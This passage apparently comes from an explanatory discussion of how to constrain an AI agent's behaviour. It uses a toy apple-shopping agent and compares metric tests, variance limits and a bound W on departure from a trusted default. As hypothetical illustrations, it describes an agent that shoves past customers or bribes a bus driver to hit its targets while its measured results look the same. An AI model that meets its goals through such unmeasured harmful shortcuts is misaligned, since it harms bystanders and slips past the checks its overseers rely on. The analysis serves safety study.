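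The data are therefore a smaller obstacle than the list of behaviours to rule out. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. If one agent waits in line and another pushes past other customers, and both bring home the same apples at the same cost in the same time, no test on those metrics can distinguish them. A tight limit on variance could encourage drastic behaviour, since an agent can make its results more predictable by bribing the bus driver to wait.

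Limiting how far the agent may depart from a trusted default offers some protection against unlisted harms. If no episode is more than $W$ times as likely under the new plan as under the default, then no consequence of those episodes is more than $W$ times as likely either, whether or not it is measured. Compared with the careful shopper, $W$ is about 1.3 for walking or staying in, 6 for maximizing or minimizing, and 25 for the bus plan. The household can calculate these numbers from the action probabilities, without recording any trips.

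This limit works only if the listed actions describe everything relevant about the agent's behaviour. If "walk" covers both strolling and shoving through a crowd, the agent can do more harm than the shopper while $W$ stays the same. A small $W$ also restricts the targets the agent can meet. An agent with a target of five apples must bring home six on at least two thirds of days, but the careful shopper does so on only about 8% of days, so the agent has to make some episodes about nine times as likely as the shopper does. The ratios multiply across steps, so in long episodes the agent has to copy the default almost exactly at every step to keep $W$ small.
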